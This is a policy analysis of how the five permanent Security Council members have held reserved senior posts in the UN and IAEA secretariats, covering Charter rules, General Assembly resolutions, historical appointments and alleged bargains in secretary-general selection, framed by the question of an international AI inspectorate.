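# Senior secretariat posts held by great powers, and what they imply for an AI inspectorate

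## Senior secretariat posts and the rules on who may hold them

The secretariat of an international organisation is its permanent staff. It prepares the meetings of the member governments, runs the programmes they agree on and, in some organisations, checks whether they keep their promises. The senior posts rank just below the head of the organisation, and most of their holders run whole departments. Under the written rules of the United Nations (UN), no senior post belongs to any state, but nationals of the same few states have held the same posts for decades. *Ringfencing and the General Assembly* (Carver, 2023) lists five Frenchmen in a row as head of UN peacekeeping from 1997 on. It lists similar runs for the other four permanent members of the Security Council (China, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), which like France can veto the Council's decisions. A post that goes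 by unwritten convention to nationals of one state is a reserved post, and critics call the practice ring-fencing.

The practice matters much more where an organisation judges whether states are keeping an agreement. The part of the organisation that checks this is called an inspectorate, and the best known belongs to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. Under Article XII of the IAEA Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the director general, who heads the secretariat and must pass the report to the Board of Governors, a council of member governments. The Board calls on the state to remedy the violation and reports the case to all members and to the UN. The director general therefore receives the inspectors' report before any government votes on it.

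No international inspectorate for artificial intelligence (AI) exists as of December 2026. If governments created one, it would most need the United States and China to take part, because the leading developers work there. Reserving top posts for their nationals would be an obvious inducement. Would this persuade the two governments to accept the inspectorate, meaning to join it, admit its inspectors, help pay for it and abide by its findings? And would it give them influence over those findings?

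### Ranks and appointing powers

The secretary-general heads the UN Secretariat, which in 2018 had about 35,000 staff in more than 210 places, according to *The Secretariat of the United Nations*. The deputy secretary-general ranks next. The General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, approved that post in 1997. Under-secretaries-general (USGs), many of whom head a department or office, rank below the deputy and above assistant secretaries-general (ASGs). The secretary-general appoints the deputy after consulting member states, and generally consults them over USGs too. The deputy's term may not outlast the secretary-general's. USGs and ASGs normally serve five-year terms, which the secretary-general may renew. Blue Smoke's *The UN's Senior Management Group*, a guide by the working group that also published Carver's briefing, describes what outsiders can establish about these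 appointments.

The UN usually announces a new Under-Secretary-General in a press release that omits the length of the contract, and it issues no release for a renewal. According to Blue Smoke, often the only way to learn when a post will fall vacant is to read the expiry date on the holder's security badge. A government whose own national holds the post presumably knows more than its rivals.

At the IAEA the rank below the director general is deputy director general (DDG), and each DDG heads a department. Under the Statute, as printed in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974), the Board of Governors appoints the director general with the approval of the General Conference of all members. Under an early text of the IAEA staff regulations, the director general appoints all other staff, including the deputies. In both organisations governments choose the head, who chooses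 the other staff, so a state that wants a particular senior post has to get it from that one person.

### What the Charter and the IAEA Statute require

Under Article 97 of the United Nations Charter, the General Assembly appoints the secretary-general "upon the recommendation of the Security Council". The Assembly may reject the recommended candidate but cannot substitute another. Each of the five permanent members can veto the recommendation, so any one of them can block a candidate or deny a sitting secretary-general a second term. The Charter gives the five no special say over lower posts, but the secretary-general, who appoints people to those posts, cannot take office without their consent.

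Article 100 forbids the secretary-general and the staff to seek or receive instructions from any government, and commits each member state not to try to influence them in their work. It does not bar a person who comes straight from a foreign ministry. The UN General Assembly's *Human resources management* (1997), resolution 51/226, expressly approves secondment, the loan of an official by a government, as consistent with Articles 100 and 101 and beneficial to both the UN and member states. An official on loan from a government must still take no orders from it. The General Assembly's *Human resources management* (1999), resolution 53/221, also approves secondment and urges the secretary-general to use it more widely.

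Article 100 also obliges the staff to avoid any action that "might reflect on their position as international officials", and Carver suggests that a pattern of recruiting from particular states is such an action. If that were right, ring-fencing would breach the Charter itself, whatever discretion the secretary-general has under lesser rules. But Carver cites no ruling to this effect, and appointing a capable French candidate after another French official is not obviously an act of subservience. The undertaking by member states seems a stronger basis for objecting to ring-fencing. Choosing staff is one of the secretary-general's responsibilities, and a government that presses for its own candidate is hard to distinguish from one that seeks to influence how the secretary-general carries out that responsibility.

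Under Article 101, the secretary-general appoints the staff "under regulations established by the General Assembly". The "paramount consideration" is to secure the highest standards of efficiency, competence and integrity, and the secretary-general must also pay "due regard" to recruiting on as wide a geographical basis as possible. *The Secretariat of the United Nations*, drawing on a case before the International Court of Justice, explains the paramount consideration as the one that normally outweighs any other, so geography may still count. For part of the staff, it counts through "desirable ranges", which set roughly how many nationals of each member state the Secretariat should employ. In 1997 this system covered 2,700 posts. The Joint Inspection Unit (1981), the UN system's own oversight body, judged that the make-up of the Secretariat had "always been far from equitable". A range is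 a number of people and gives no state a claim to a particular post. A reserved post fits neither requirement of Article 101, because it limits the search to one nationality before anyone compares candidates on merit, and it favours the countries that are least short of posts.

The staff article of the IAEA Statute, Article VII, follows the UN Charter closely. The director general and the staff may not seek or receive instructions from any source outside the Agency, and members may not seek to influence them. On taking office the director general swears an oath, which the IAEA publishes, not to accept instructions from any government. Like the Charter, the article puts merit first in choosing staff. The English text in the Gesetzblatt der DDR then lists two other considerations, geographical breadth and "the contributions of members to the Agency". The Charter has no phrase like the second.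 That phrase reserves no post for anyone and ranks below merit, but a large contributor could cite it to support a claim to a post, and the same state would have no such written rule to cite at the UN.

### The General Assembly's rule against reserved posts

The Assembly has objected to reserved posts for more than four decades. Carver's chronology of its texts starts in 1980 with resolution 35/210, in which the Assembly reaffirmed that no post should be "the exclusive preserve" of any state or group of states. Six years later, in resolution 41/206 B, it called on the secretary-general to "strive" to replace each departing under-secretary-general or assistant secretary-general with somebody from another country, unless there were exceptional circumstances.

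Later resolutions cite the UN General Assembly's *Revitalization of the United Nations Secretariat* (1992), resolution 46/232, more than any other text. It established that, as a general rule, no one should succeed a compatriot in a senior post, and that no state's nationals should have a monopoly on senior posts. The Assembly adopted it without a vote, so the permanent members did not vote against a rule aimed largely at them. In 1999 the Assembly brought all the elements together in resolution 53/221, and from 2003 to 2007 it required the secretary-general to report on the matter.

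After 2007 the UN General Assembly's wording became weaker. The Assembly turned first to geographical balance in general, and from 2015 it dealt with the subject in resolutions about its own working methods. *Revitalization of the work of the General Assembly*, adopted in 2017 as resolution 71/323, only recalls the principle that "as a general rule" there should be no monopoly on senior posts. In 2021 the Assembly welcomed the secretary-general's efforts towards balance and cited older resolutions by number, without stating the principle itself.

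Carver, writing in May 2023, saw a steady decline, which the Assembly partly reversed that September. In resolution 77/335, the UN General Assembly's *Revitalization of the work of the General Assembly* for that year, it restored the 1980 sentence about the "exclusive preserve" without qualification. The Assembly also asked the Secretariat's human resources office for a breakdown of which agency heads and senior managers come from the permanent members. The latest text, resolution 79/327, the UN General Assembly's *Revitalization of the work of the General Assembly* (2025), cites the resolutions of 1992 and 2023 without restating the ban, but requests a public call for candidates in all senior appointments and regular lists of coming vacancies.

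| Year | Resolution | No post an "exclusive preserve" | No compatriot as successor | No monopoly | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 35/210 | yes | – | – | none |
| 1986 | 41/206 B | – | yes | – | "exceptional circumstances" |
| 1992 | 46/232 | – | yes | yes | "as a general rule", before both clauses |
| 1997 | 51/226 | yes | – | – | none |
| 1999 | 53/221 | yes | yes | yes | "as a general rule", after the "preserve" clause |
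| 2017 | 71/323 | – | – | yes | "as a general rule" |
| 2021 | 75/325 | – | – | – | older texts cited only |
| 2023 | 77/335 | yes | – | – | none |
| 2025 | 79/327 | – | – | – | older texts cited only |

The Assembly has also decided to consider these resolutions only every three years, starting with the session that opens in 2028, unless it sees a need to act sooner. A secretary-general who takes office in 2027 may well fill most senior posts before the Assembly revisits the resolutions' wording.

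### The dispute over "as a general rule"

Carver reports that permanent members wanting to protect their posts insist on adding the words "as a general rule" whenever the Assembly condemns ring-fencing. The phrase allows exceptions, and no resolution limits their number or names anyone other than the secretary-general to judge them.

Carver gives three answers. First, the Assembly has several times stated its objection without the phrase, as in 1980. Second, Carver argues that the Assembly began using the phrase to qualify the whole objection only in 2017, and did so again in 2019; in the texts of 1999 to 2007, the phrase did not qualify the "exclusive preserve" sentence. Third, a departure from a general rule has to be exceptional, whereas ring-fencing departs from the rule regularly and predictably.

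The second answer is weaker than Carver makes it. In the 1992 resolution, the phrase already comes before both the clause on succession and the clause on monopoly, and there is no separate "exclusive preserve" sentence to fall back on. In 2017 the Assembly dropped the clause on succession and kept the phrase. This was a loss because anyone can check whether one Chinese official has followed another, while people can argue about how long a run has to be to count as a "monopoly".

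Carver is surely right about the meaning of the words. If five successive holders of a post come from one country, the exception has become the rule. In practice, though, no single decision can be blamed for the breach, because each appointment can pass as the permitted exception and the breach is visible only across the series. This is why the lapsed duty to report back mattered, and why Carver wants the secretary-general to explain every departure from the rule promptly and in public.

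### How far the secretary-general's discretion reaches

Secretaries-general have their own defence, based on resolution 51/226. The Assembly used that resolution to restrict a discretionary power that it thought had spread too far, though Carver and Blue Smoke both write that the resolution "gives" the secretary-general discretion to make top appointments outside the established procedures. The Assembly first deplored the number of exceptions to the ordinary recruitment procedures. It then asked for all vacancies to be announced, on the understanding that the discretionary power "should be limited to" the secretary-general's own office, the USG and ASG levels, and special envoys.

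The secretary-general may skip the usual steps of a competition when filling certain senior posts, which happen to be exactly the ones that powerful states want. But this discretion concerns procedure, and does not extend to choosing only among Americans. In the same resolution, the Assembly reaffirmed that no post is any state's exclusive preserve, "including at the highest level".

The secretary-general's lawyers took a broader view in their pleadings in *Bertucci v Secretary-General*, a case before the UN Appeals Tribunal. They called the power "vast" and argued that it let the secretary-general set aside the rules for ordinary staff selection. The Assembly had emphasised in resolution 53/221, two years after resolution 51/226, that the secretary-general's discretionary powers should conform to the Charter, the staff regulations and the Assembly's own mandates.

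The Assembly's resolutions on appointments may not bind the secretary-general, though Carver argues that they do. Article 101 has the secretary-general appoint staff under regulations that the Assembly establishes, and Carver reasons that these resolutions are in substance such regulations. But the Assembly has mostly phrased them as requests, and when it objected in 1990 it also acknowledged that appointments are at the secretary-general's discretion. The Assembly also has a more formal instrument, the Staff Regulations. In their 2023 edition, Regulation 4.2, which governs appointments, repeats the Charter's words on merit and geography but does not bar an official's compatriot from succeeding them.

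## Which UN posts the permanent members have held since 1946

A few months after the Charter took effect, the first secretary-general, Trygve Lie of Norway, began dividing his departments among the five permanent members. Lie had hoped to choose more freely. Thant Myint-U (2016), in *The Next Secretary-General, Secretariat Reform, and the Vexed Question of Senior Appointments*, writes that Lie tried and failed to recruit the editor of *The Economist* to head economic affairs. Governments already expected the five to have senior posts, and Lie asked the five for names.

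The United States received the post for administration and finance, the Soviet Union the post for Security Council affairs, France the post for social affairs, Britain the post for economic affairs, and China the post for trusteeship (the supervision of territories that were not yet independent). The Nationalist government held China's seat until the People's Republic took it over in 1971. These were five of the eight assistant secretary-general posts, which then ranked directly below Secretary-General Trygve Lie.

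The UN's founders had tried to prevent governments from having this kind of influence over appointments. In the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, the secretary-general could appoint staff only with the approval of the League's Council. The founders thought the office had been too weak, and they let the UN's secretary-general appoint staff without such approval. Within a year, the strongest governments had regained much of their influence over appointments through custom, although the rules no longer gave it to them.

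### How reserved posts lost their power

The Soviet Union's department served the Security Council, where the five permanent members have their veto, so the Soviet share looked valuable. But the Soviet government openly rejected the idea that impartial civil servants should run UN departments, and it replaced its assistant secretary-general every two years. The US government then insisted on holding the department's deputy post. Thant Myint-U judged that this practically guaranteed the department would be powerless throughout the Cold War.

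Thant Myint-U does not explain the mechanism, but turnover and distrust probably both contributed. A head who leaves after two years depends on people who know the files, and here the second in command was a rival power's national. Other officials also had reason to keep sensitive papers from Soviet colleagues. *Who Runs the International System* (Novosad and Werker, 2014) quotes a 1985 US Senate intelligence report that classed about a quarter of the Soviet nationals in the Secretariat as intelligence officers. That figure may be biased, since it came from the Soviet Union's Cold War rival, but the suspicion alone would have been enough for officials to send work elsewhere.

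Dag Hammarskjöld of Sweden, who succeeded Lie in 1953, replaced nearly all of Lie's assistant secretaries-general, but the Soviet government insisted on keeping its department and pressed him to take its nominee. Hammarskjöld objected that he did not want "a cat in a bag", and the Soviet ambassador answered that Hammarskjöld had been one himself. They settled on the Soviet ambassador in Stockholm, whom Hammarskjöld knew, so the post stayed with a Soviet national but Hammarskjöld had some say in who it was.

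He then let people he felt bound to accept run departments, but moved his core functions into what became known as the "Offices of the Secretary-General". These included "special political affairs", from which the peacekeeping department later grew. Its head, Ralph Bunche, was an American, but other governments regarded him as an international civil servant of complete integrity rather than as Washington's nominee.

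Kurt Waldheim of Austria, secretary-general from 1972, also kept the most sensitive political work from both superpowers' nominees. He accepted President Nixon's nominee, the congressman Bradford Morse, as head of "political and General Assembly affairs", and the Soviet nominee, Arkady Shevchenko, as head of "political and Security Council affairs". He gave the sensitive work to the long-serving UN official Brian Urquhart and to Roberto Guyer of Argentina. Bunche had recently died, and Waldheim judged that replacing him with another American would serve nobody's interest, least of all Washington's.

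All this depended on the secretary-general being able to assign the work elsewhere. In the early 1990s Boutros Boutros-Ghali of Egypt abolished the separate offices. He turned the special political affairs office into the Department of Peacekeeping Operations and merged the other political offices into a Department of Political Affairs. He had found 28 officials of under-secretary-general rank reporting to him and wanted a tidier organisation. The change also seems to have made the departments much more attractive to states, because the national who headed one was now in charge of the actual work.

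### The Soviet college and Bunche's recusal

Hammarskjöld's death in 1961 gave the Soviet government an opening to propose a more radical change, a "college" of senior officials who would each represent an international bloc. Novosad and Werker describe the plan as three under-secretaries, one each for the Western, Eastern and non-aligned countries, and remark that it would have made explicit the allegiance that officials often kept to their home countries. That was the plan's best feature, but it would also have given up on Article 100, under which officials take no instructions from governments. If the three had needed one another's agreement, each would have had a veto inside the Secretariat, in addition to the vetoes that already existed in the Council.

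U Thant of Burma, who became secretary-general in 1961, refused to let governments dictate his senior appointments. When France pressed for Philippe de Seynes as chief of staff, U Thant told the French that they were welcome to veto his own appointment. The Soviet government fell back on demanding that he settle the names of senior officials before it approved him, and finally dropped that demand too. This account comes from U Thant's grandson, Thant Myint-U, who may slightly overstate his firmness, but the proposed college was never created.

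The member states got a group of eight "principal advisers", from the United States, the Soviet Union, Brazil, Czechoslovakia, France, India, Nigeria and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). The group met every month for a while, and then U Thant let it lapse. In 1966 the Soviet government tried again, saying it would support a second term for U Thant only if he reduced the powers of his Indian chief of staff, C. V. Narasimhan, and set up an advisory board that included both Bunche and a Soviet under-secretary-general. U Thant first let it be known that he did not want a second term, and then took one on condition that he could decide senior posts himself. His willingness to leave helped him bargain, and few of his successors could do the same.

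According to Thant Myint-U, top UN officials in 1962 were still expected to step aside from matters that directly concerned their own governments. Bunche, an American who held one of the most important jobs under the secretary-general, therefore took no part in the UN's handling of the Cuban Missile Crisis that year. His recusal made it harder for the Soviet side to dismiss the UN's mediation as American, but it also deprived U Thant of his most experienced adviser during the crisis.

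### From a share of the posts to particular posts

By the 1980s many people believed that each permanent member was sure of a post at under-secretary-general rank, though the particular post could still change. Boutros-Ghali gave more than half of the top posts to nationals of the five, and invited the first President Bush to nominate an American for administration and management. At that time a Russian, Vladimir Petrovsky, ran political affairs, and a Briton, Marrack Goulding, ran peacekeeping. Goulding later moved to political affairs, and Kofi Annan of Ghana took over peacekeeping. The distribution of posts in 1995 was a poor guide to today's pattern.

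The French claim to peacekeeping came first. Annan became secretary-general in 1997 after a hard contest in which France long backed a second term for Boutros-Ghali. The French government insisted on the peacekeeping post, and Annan gave it to Bernard Miyet and later to Jean-Marie Guéhenno. No country yet had a claim to political affairs, and under Annan the post went to a Briton and then to Ibrahim Gambari of Nigeria. Humanitarian affairs went to Yasushi Akashi of Japan and then to Sérgio Vieira de Mello of Brazil.

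Most of the other claims date from 2007, when Ban Ki-moon of South Korea took office as secretary-general. Ban replaced Gambari with an American, Lynn Pascoe, and made a Briton, John Holmes, head of humanitarian affairs. *Exploring Member State Dominance Over UN Senior Appointments*, published by the NYU Center on International Cooperation in 2024, reports that at the start of his term Ban allocated political affairs to the United States, humanitarian affairs to Britain, economic and social affairs to China, and a lower post, assistant secretary-general for rule of law and security institutions, to Russia. His successor, António Guterres of Portugal, kept to this allocation. *Backroom Deals*, by Donaldson and Carver, found from more than 40 interviews that candidates for secretary-general have long traded promises for support.

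In 2017 Guterres added the post of head of a new Office of Counter-Terrorism and gave it to a Russian, Vladimir Voronkov. Carver reported in 2023 that people at the UN widely understood the post to be Russia's, but Global Observatory's *Why Race and Gender Matter in National Monopolies at the UN*, published in late 2024, noted that one holder is too few to establish a pattern.

### The holders in late 2026

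Several of the posts have changed hands or come up for renewal since those counts. The clearest recent test was at the World Food Programme, where the top post was evidently reserved for an American despite an open call for candidates. According to Reuters' *UN accepts Trump nominee to head World Food Programme* (2026), 54 people applied and nine made the shortlist. Guterres and Qu Dongyu, the Chinese head of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, share the decision, and they recommended President Trump's nominee, Luke Lindberg. Xinhua's *U.S. official Lindberg appointed WFP chief* (2026) reports that he was appointed on 18 September, succeeding another American, Cindy McCain.

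Americans also still led two other bodies in autumn 2026. DiCarlo briefed the Security Council as head of political affairs in October (DiCarlo 2026, *Remarks by USG DiCarlo to the Security Council on Sudan*), and Russell spoke as executive director of UNICEF, the UN children's fund, in November (Russell 2026, *Unicef Executive Director Catherine Russell Remarks At the Paris Peace Forum*).

The leadership of the UN's counter-terrorism office is less settled. allAfrica's *International Cooperation Critical As Terrorism Threat Evolves* (2026) names Alexandre Zouev as acting head in June. The office still had an acting head in November, when two Russian deputy foreign ministers met that official in Moscow, according to RIA Novosti's *В МИД России обсудили с главой УКТ ООН борьбу с глобальными угрозами* (2026).

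| Post | State with the run | Successive nationals, and date of the count | Latest known holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political and peacebuilding affairs | United States | three since 2007 (2024) | Rosemary DiCarlo, October 2026 |
| Peace operations | France | five (2023) or six (2024) since 1997 | a French national, 2024 |
| Humanitarian affairs | Britain | six since 2007 (late 2024) | Tom Fletcher, late 2024 |
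| Economic and social affairs | China | four since 2007 (2024) | a Chinese national, 2024 |
| Counter-terrorism | Russia | one from 2017 (2024) | Alexandre Zouev, acting, June 2026 |
| UN Office at Geneva | Russia | three, in 1993–2011 and from 2019 (2024) | a Russian national, 2024 |
| UN Office at Vienna | none since 2020 | three Italians, 1992–2010; one Russian, 2010–2020 (2024) | no current run, 2024 |
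| UNICEF | United States | eight since 1947 (2024) | Catherine Russell, November 2026 |
| World Food Programme | United States | seven since 1992 (2026) | Luke Lindberg, September 2026 |

The British total rose from five to six in October 2024, when Guterres chose Tom Fletcher, a former ambassador, despite open protest from people who wanted him to end the run of British appointments. Sources disagree on the French total. Carver listed five heads of peacekeeping in 2023, while the NYU Center on International Cooperation counted six a year later without naming them.

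Russia's claim is to one of the two UN offices in Geneva and Vienna, and it seems not to mind much which one. When the run of Russian heads in Geneva ended in 2011, a Russian had already been running the Vienna office for a year. A Russian took over in Geneva again in 2019, shortly before the Vienna term ended. The NYU count calls this a "roving ring-fence".

The whole table may soon be out of date, because Guterres leaves at the end of December 2026 and the next secretary-general will have to decide whether to keep the allocation. The Security Council had still not agreed on a successor in early December, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026).

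### NYU's count of 30 posts

To find out how common the practice is beyond a few famous posts, the NYU Center on International Cooperation looked at all under-secretary-general and assistant secretary-general posts in the UN itself and in its funds and programmes. It left out the specialised agencies, which are legally separate organisations. A post counted if more than one national of the same state had held it since Ban's term began in 2007, and the researchers traced runs that had started earlier back to their beginning. They found 30 such posts, including 23 in the Secretariat, or about 15 per cent of the Secretariat's posts at those two ranks.

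The United States held 12 of the 30 posts, Britain five, Russia two, and France and China one each, for a total of 21. The US figure is 13 in the study's text but 12 in its table. The table must be right, because the study's total for Western states, coincidentally also 21, does not add up otherwise.

Two consecutive holders of the same nationality is a low threshold for a run, and some of the runs surely have innocent explanations. Eight Ethiopians in succession commanded the UN force in Abyei, a territory disputed between Sudan and South Sudan, presumably because Ethiopia supplied most of the troops. Two Canadians in a row in Cyprus could easily be chance. Ten of the 30 runs had ended by 2024. Of the 20 still going, the United States had eight and the permanent members together had 14. The method also misses the counter-terrorism office, because it had had only one head.

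Still, the five stand out much more in long runs than in appointments generally. They had 70 per cent of the repeated runs, while Global Observatory, citing other NYU figures, puts their share of senior appointments between 1995 and 2022 at just over 20 per cent. Even 20 per cent is a lot for five states out of 193, though they have about a quarter of the world's people, most of them Chinese.

### Sixty years of senior staff

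Novosad and Werker measured the share of all senior posts that each country has held. They traced the nationality of every senior official listed in the UN's yearbooks from 1947 to 2007. The lists grew from 26 posts in 1950 to just over 100 in 2000. Two people with decades of UN experience checked the lists and graded the posts by importance, which made little difference to the results.

Relative to population, small, rich democracies have held the most senior posts. Sweden has had about 0.1 per cent of the world's people since 1950 but 4.3 per cent of the senior posts, and Norway, Finland, New Zealand and Ireland also rank near the top. Americans held between 20 and 25 per cent of the posts in the 1950s, but their share later fell substantially. China averaged about 1 per cent over the whole period, and the Soviet Union's share hardly ever exceeded its share of world population. A permanent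 member's advantage therefore lies in which posts it holds and for how long, which a count of all senior staff does not measure.

Assessed UN dues account for about 70 per cent of the variation between countries in their share of senior posts, and population for 11 per cent. But dues follow the size of the economy so closely that one cannot tell from the data whether paying for the UN matters separately from being rich. When Novosad and Werker allowed for several such factors together, the most reliable predictor was the number of embassies a country keeps abroad. Governments that put effort into diplomacy seem to get more of their people into these posts.

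They also tried to measure influence through allies. If a Canadian official sees the world much as an American does, the United States loses little influence when a Canadian replaces an American. So they weighted each country's posts by how closely it voted with the United States in the General Assembly. The posts Americans lost went largely to countries that had been US allies in 1950. If those countries had kept voting as they did then, American influence would hardly have declined, but their votes have diverged from those of the United States since the 1980s.

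The measure is based on the assumption that officials act in line with their governments' votes. Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids this, and at least one official, Bunche, did not do it. The data end in 2007, so they cannot be used to test Ban's allocation of posts that year.

### How old the claims are

Carver writes that powerful states have sought to monopolise certain roles "from the earliest days of the UN", but gives no evidence from before 1980. Thant Myint-U accepts that the five permanent members have always expected senior posts, but says the claim some of them make to specific posts is "relatively new".

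Thant Myint-U has the stronger case on the departments in New York. None of Lie's five allocations survives. Security Council affairs, once the Soviet department, eventually became part of the political department that Americans now run. Economic and social affairs, which Lie gave to Britain and France, are now under a Chinese official, and trusteeship no longer matters because the territories became independent. The French claim to peacekeeping is about 30 years old, and the American, British and Chinese claims in the table's first four rows are about 20 years old.

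Moscow's case is different. The Soviet government received the Security Council affairs post in 1946, the UN's first year, refused to give it up under Hammarskjöld, and still had its nominee there under Waldheim in the 1970s. Its claim to that specific post therefore lasted about three decades. Thant Myint-U partly acknowledges this by calling the practice under Ban stronger than at any time "since the Cold War".

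Americans have run UNICEF without a break since 1947. This is the oldest such claim by a country, but it falls outside Thant Myint-U's definition, which covers only posts at headquarters. In the 1990s Boutros-Ghali turned down the US government's first nominee for the job but still appointed an American. He later wrote that the dispute had soured his relations with the US ambassador, Madeleine Albright, more than anything else.

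## How a post comes to be reserved and why it stays reserved

Most current claims to UN posts date from a new secretary-general's first year: Annan's in 1997, Ban's in 2007 or Guterres's in 2017. The timing suggests that candidates for secretary-general promise posts while they still need the permanent members' consent.

To be recommended for UN Secretary-General, a candidate needs at least nine of the Security Council's 15 votes and no veto from its five permanent members. The Council has never recommended more than one person at a time, according to *Power, Process and Participation* (2026) by Security Council Report, a research organisation. The General Assembly has never rejected the Council's choice, as the Lowy Institute's *Asking "who will be the next UN Secretary-General" is the wrong question* points out. A candidate who wins the Council's vote therefore gets the job.

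### How a candidate learns of an objection

The Council tests candidates in straw polls, informal secret ballots that it can repeat as often as it likes. They began in 1981, when China was vetoing Kurt Waldheim's bid for a third term and the United States was vetoing his rival, Salim Ahmed Salim of Tanzania. After 16 formal ballots without a result, the Council's president, Olara Otunnu of Uganda, persuaded both men to step aside. He then asked the permanent members to mark on blue papers which of nine new candidates they would discourage, and all 15 members to mark on white papers which they would encourage. The Council used this process to settle on Javier Pérez de Cuéllar of Peru.

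Council members now receive a separate ballot for each candidate and mark it "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion expressed". In the early rounds all the ballots look alike, so a candidate who receives two "discourage" votes cannot tell whether either came from a member with a veto. Katja Creutz of the Finnish Institute of International Affairs calls the results of these rounds indicative at best. In later rounds the permanent members vote on red paper, and a red "discourage" is a warning of a veto.

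Even a red ballot does not identify the government that cast it. In 2016 members marked their ballots with identical pens and folded each one three times, and the president shredded them after every round. The candidate has to guess which of five governments objected and then find out what would change its mind. PassBlue's *Backroom Deals Behind Secretary-General Candidate Races* describes heavy pressure at this point to accommodate the suspected government. The uncertainty probably helps the other permanent members too, since it gives the candidate reason to please all five.

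The conversations that follow seem to be discreet. In Envoy's *Murky Backroom Deals Keep Secretary-General Selection Process in the Shadows*, Ben Donaldson, a co-author of *Backroom Deals*, says former candidates told him that governments indicate "where the red lines are" rather than crudely offering a trade. Some governments don't name a post and just expect the winner to owe them a favour.

The December 1996 contest for Secretary-General shows how the procedure works. The United States had vetoed a second term for Boutros Boutros-Ghali three weeks earlier, and four new African candidates had come forward. On 10 December the Council held two polls. The second used coloured ballots, which showed that one permanent member opposed Annan. Diplomats widely believed it was France. Annan gained votes over the next five rounds, but the objection remained until the eighth round, on 13 December,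 and the Council recommended him the day it was lifted. According to Security Council Report, the general understanding was that France had changed its position after being promised a senior UN post.

A candidate cannot keep such a promise until taking office, because only the secretary-general can make the appointment. By then the Council has voted, and a government that supported the candidate has no formal way to enforce the promise. It has to rely on the secretary-general's continuing need for its goodwill.

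Later secretaries-general inherit the expectation even if they promised nothing. Pérez de Cuéllar refused to campaign for the job and said that a successful secretary-general must be indebted to no one. He filled most of his top posts with career UN officials, but gave the political post that Thant Myint-U calls the "American post" to an American from Chase Manhattan Bank.

### The cases in "Backroom Deals"

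Donaldson and Carver's study, which the 1 for 8 Billion campaign published on 24 June 2026, is the fullest attempt so far to document these bargains. It draws on more than 40 interviews with former diplomats, candidates and senior officials. It describes 13 alleged attempts to get something in return for support, about half of which apparently succeeded. Every permanent member appears in at least one of the 13. The main cases are in the PassBlue article, which the campaign's coordinator, Aditi Gorur, wrote with Carver and a third contributor.

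The earliest of these concerns Waldheim, whom the Council chose in December 1971. He created a post of under-secretary-general for political affairs, trusteeship and decolonisation and gave it to a Chinese national, seemingly so that China would not block him. China vetoed Waldheim in the early ballots and abstained in the later ones, which fits this account. But permanent members expected a senior post anyway, and Waldheim might well have given a Chinese official one without a bargain. China also did not gain a lasting claim to the post, since its present run of appointments is in another department.

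The study's account of Annan and France matches the one in Security Council Report and the one Thant Myint-U gave ten years earlier. Of the alleged bargains, this one has the best support from other sources.

According to the study, the United States backed Ban in 2006 and received the UN's most senior political post in return. Britain had asked for the same post and settled for humanitarian affairs. Ban's 2007 allocation of posts, as reported by the NYU Center on International Cooperation, fits this account but does not show that he had promised the posts during the campaign.

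The last of the main cases dates from 2016, when Russia allegedly asked for a senior headquarters post in return for accepting Guterres. It received the new Office of Counter-Terrorism. Envoy adds the allegation that Guterres appointed a Spaniard as his senior policy adviser at the request of Spain, then an elected member of the Council. Spain had no veto, but its vote counted towards the nine votes needed. When journalists asked about this, the UN's spokesperson declined to comment on reports tied to the coming election.

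The polling figures in Security Council Report show no red-ballot objection to either Ban or Guterres. Ban received one "discourage" vote in each of the first three polls of 2006 and none in the fourth, the one with coloured ballots. Guterres had two or three opponents in most of the early rounds of 2016 and none in the only coloured round. PassBlue calls the late rounds, with their red ballots, the most dangerous moment for such deals, but if Ban and Guterres made bargains, they made them earlier, presumably because they already knew or guessed which governments might object. Among these cases, only Annan's shows a red ballot that changed after an alleged promise.

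These claims remain allegations. The evidence is mostly interviews, some of them off the record, about events up to 55 years ago. The publisher is an advocacy group that wants to change the selection process, and Carver also wrote the 2023 briefing on ring-fencing, so the two works are not independent evidence. Many of the appointments also have an innocent explanation, since any new secretary-general has to work with the five permanent members and may offer them posts without having promised anything. Still, the accounts of 1996 come from several different sources, and it would be surprising if France were the only government to have tried.

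### Refusals and slates

About half of the alleged attempts seem to have failed, so a permanent member's demand is open to negotiation. In the best-known refusal, in 1961, U Thant told France that it could veto him if it wanted a French chief of staff so badly, and France gave way.

U Thant was in an unusually strong position. Dag Hammarskjöld had just died in a plane crash, and the UN needed an acting secretary-general. Security Council Report notes that U Thant had strong support from African and Asian states and from the Non-Aligned Movement, the countries that belonged to neither Cold War bloc. A French veto would have offended dozens of governments over one job in his office. A candidate in a crowded field has much less protection from a veto, because a permanent member can support somebody else.

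Ban pushed back in a more limited way. In 2015 the British government nominated one person to head humanitarian affairs. Ban rejected the nominee and asked Britain for several candidates to choose from. He picked Stephen O'Brien, who was also British.

Asking for a slate of candidates was already official practice. According to Thant Myint-U, who cites a 2011 report by the Joint Inspection Unit, the secretary-general affirmed that no post was reserved for any state, but said that if he decided a certain post should go to a certain nationality, he would ask for a slate and would not accept a sole nominee. The second statement undoes much of the first. A slate lets the secretary-general reject a weak or unsuitable person, which matters a good deal in a humanitarian emergency, but everyone the government did not nominate remains excluded. The government also controls the list, so it could offer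 one serious candidate and two who have no chance.

### Why the claims persist

Any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto a secretary-general's bid for a second five-year term. Ban told the Council in December 2025 that the two-term system leaves secretaries-general "overly dependent" on these members, and he proposed a single seven-year term. In 1996, one veto denied Boutros-Ghali a second term even though he was the only candidate.

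But reappointment cannot be the whole explanation. Guterres secured his second term in June 2021 and could hardly expect a third, yet he chose another Briton for humanitarian affairs in 2024 and backed another American for the World Food Programme in September 2026, with just over three months left in office. Ban was also in his second term when he asked Britain for a slate of candidates, though he could have opened the post to all nationalities. A single seven-year term would therefore remove one source of pressure but not the others.

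Money is one reason posts are reserved. The NYU Center on International Cooperation mentions that a secretary-general may be seeking funds when making senior appointments. Tom Fletcher, the British head of humanitarian affairs, has said that one donor told him it would like to give more, asked for a private talk, and then said it wanted three jobs in his organisation. He counted such governments among his "most principled donors". The secretary-general also needs the permanent members' cooperation in the Council every week, regardless of who provides the funds.

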